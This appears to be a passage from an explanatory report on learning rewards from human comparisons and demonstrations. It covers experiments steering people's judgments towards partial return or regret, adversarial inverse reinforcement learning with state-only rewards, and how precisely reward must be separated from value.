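Instead of finding a model that fits people's answers, developers can try to get answers that fit their model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game, after teaching everyone its rewards. They steered some people towards partial return and others towards regret, and compared each group with a control group. To steer people, they:

- displayed each clip's partial return or regret while people chose, without telling them to use it
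- taught people to calculate one of the two scores and practise choosing by it
- changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers also repeated the training experiment, this time ending with a new game in which people judged a spaceship travelling to Earth. The table shows whether people's answers moved closer to the intended account.

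| Change | People in each steered group | People in control group | Moved towards partial return | Moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret) | 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, new game | 10 | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| New question | 9 | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

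Displaying the scores worked well, but it isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the true reward. Training people is practical if it carries over to tasks with unknown rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning to calculate regret and then a new game, and those trained in regret did report more trouble concentrating. The control group's answers were also fairly close to regret already, which left less room for improvement.

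The researchers reworded the question again in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. There, regret differs from the change in expected return, which also includes luck. A question about decision-making did not significantly move answers towards regret. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move answers towards the change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret. Wording therefore affects people's answers, but its effects are hard to predict.

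In most cases, the changes also led to better reward functions. Near-optimal driving became more common even when people trained in regret judged the new game, although their answers hadn't moved measurably closer to regret. The clearest exception was training in partial return within the same game, where people's answers matched the model better but the policies were worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to partial return leaving open whether the van should finish, so people who follow it more closely may give fewer accidental clues about that.

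These results are encouraging but tentative. The statistical tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although a single person gave as many as 50, so the evidence from nine or ten people per group is weaker than the p-values suggest. Instructions may also be easier to follow in a game with dollar amounts than in one without them. In the Atari experiments, contractors told to judge only the visible outcome still rewarded hitting the ball.

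Steering people towards partial return is the only one of these changes that could let the standard method learn the true reward, but it yields little information in tasks where reward is rare. Most short clips of chess contain no win or loss, so someone who judges only immediate outcomes would call nearly all of them equal. Steering people towards regret gives more informative answers, but the developer has to treat them as information about advantages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds. In a lottery, for example, judgments based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, and judgments based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

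### Separating reward from foresight in demonstrations

Demonstrations present the same problem, since an expert's actions reflect both what they want and how they expect to get it. Fu and colleagues address this with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries to imitate the expert while a classifier tries to tell them apart. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as

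$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,s')}}{e^{f(s,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Training alternates between improving the classifier and rewarding the policy for moves that look like the expert's. When neither the classifier nor the policy can improve further, f equals the expert's advantage. The function g can depend only on the current state, and the rest of f is a potential-based shaping term built from h. In deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, g becomes the true reward and h the optimal value, each up to a constant. The developer keeps g and discards h, just as Marklund and Van Roy discard V̂.

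Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" if it produces the same best policy as the true reward however actions change the state. They prove that a reward must depend only on the state to have this property in all environments. Conversely, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one environment will work in all of them, but only if the learner can separate functions of the current state from functions of the next state in that first environment.

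A corridor where the robot can't stay in place shows why this condition matters. The robot always alternates between even and odd cells, so the learner can add 5 to h in every even cell and keep f the same by adding 5 to g in even cells and subtracting 5γ from g in odd ones. The change doesn't affect the classifier's output, and it makes no difference while the robot has to alternate. But if a later version of the robot can stand still, it can stop in an even cell and collect an extra reward of 5 at every step. Demonstrations in which the robot could also stay in place would have ruled this out.

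The method passed the tests with the changed maze and the disabled robot. In tasks where nothing changed, it did about as well as a method that only imitates the expert, so separating reward from value reduced performance little, if at all. *f-IRL* (2020) proves that a different way of learning from demonstrations also recovers a state-only reward up to a constant.

The state-only restriction is a problem when people care about actions themselves, such as braking hard or using fuel. A developer can sometimes include these in the state, for example by recording the car's last action, but the theorems then apply to this larger state. The experts in the tests were also policies trained on the true reward, with no mistaken beliefs. When a person with mistaken beliefs demonstrates a bad plan, the demonstration shows only that they thought it would work. Marklund and Van Roy argue that comparisons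 may need weaker assumptions than demonstrations in such cases, because people who judge a clip can see how the actions turned out.

### How much separation is enough

Joint fitting has an advantage over the standard method even when its estimates are poor. If its assumptions hold, the remaining errors come from limited data, so more comparisons reduce them. Joint fitting also makes ensembles more useful, because models fitted to different samples should disagree wherever the data don't determine how to separate reward from value.

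However, the remaining errors may have to be very small. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the agent gets trapped at the instrumental goal if the reward it learns there exceeds 1.25. The correct reward is −1, so this is an error of 2.25, or 11% of the range from −1 to 20. The average error in the grid was close to that after 15,000 comparisons. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, an error of 0.2% of the range is enough to trap the agent. Since random error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, reducing it from 10% to 0.2% would take about 2,500 times as many comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think developers might design future AI systems to separate ends from means, but warn that perfect separation "may be too difficult".

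Learning advantages and acting on them is much easier in this example. With M = 1,000, moving on from the instrumental goal has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of about −2, so people who judge by regret would prefer moving on 88% of the time. A few dozen comparisons would be enough to learn which action is better, without learning the size of the terminal reward. But this works only because people already know that the agent should move on. If they were wrong, or if the environment later changed, the agent would need a separate reward function to work out a better plan.
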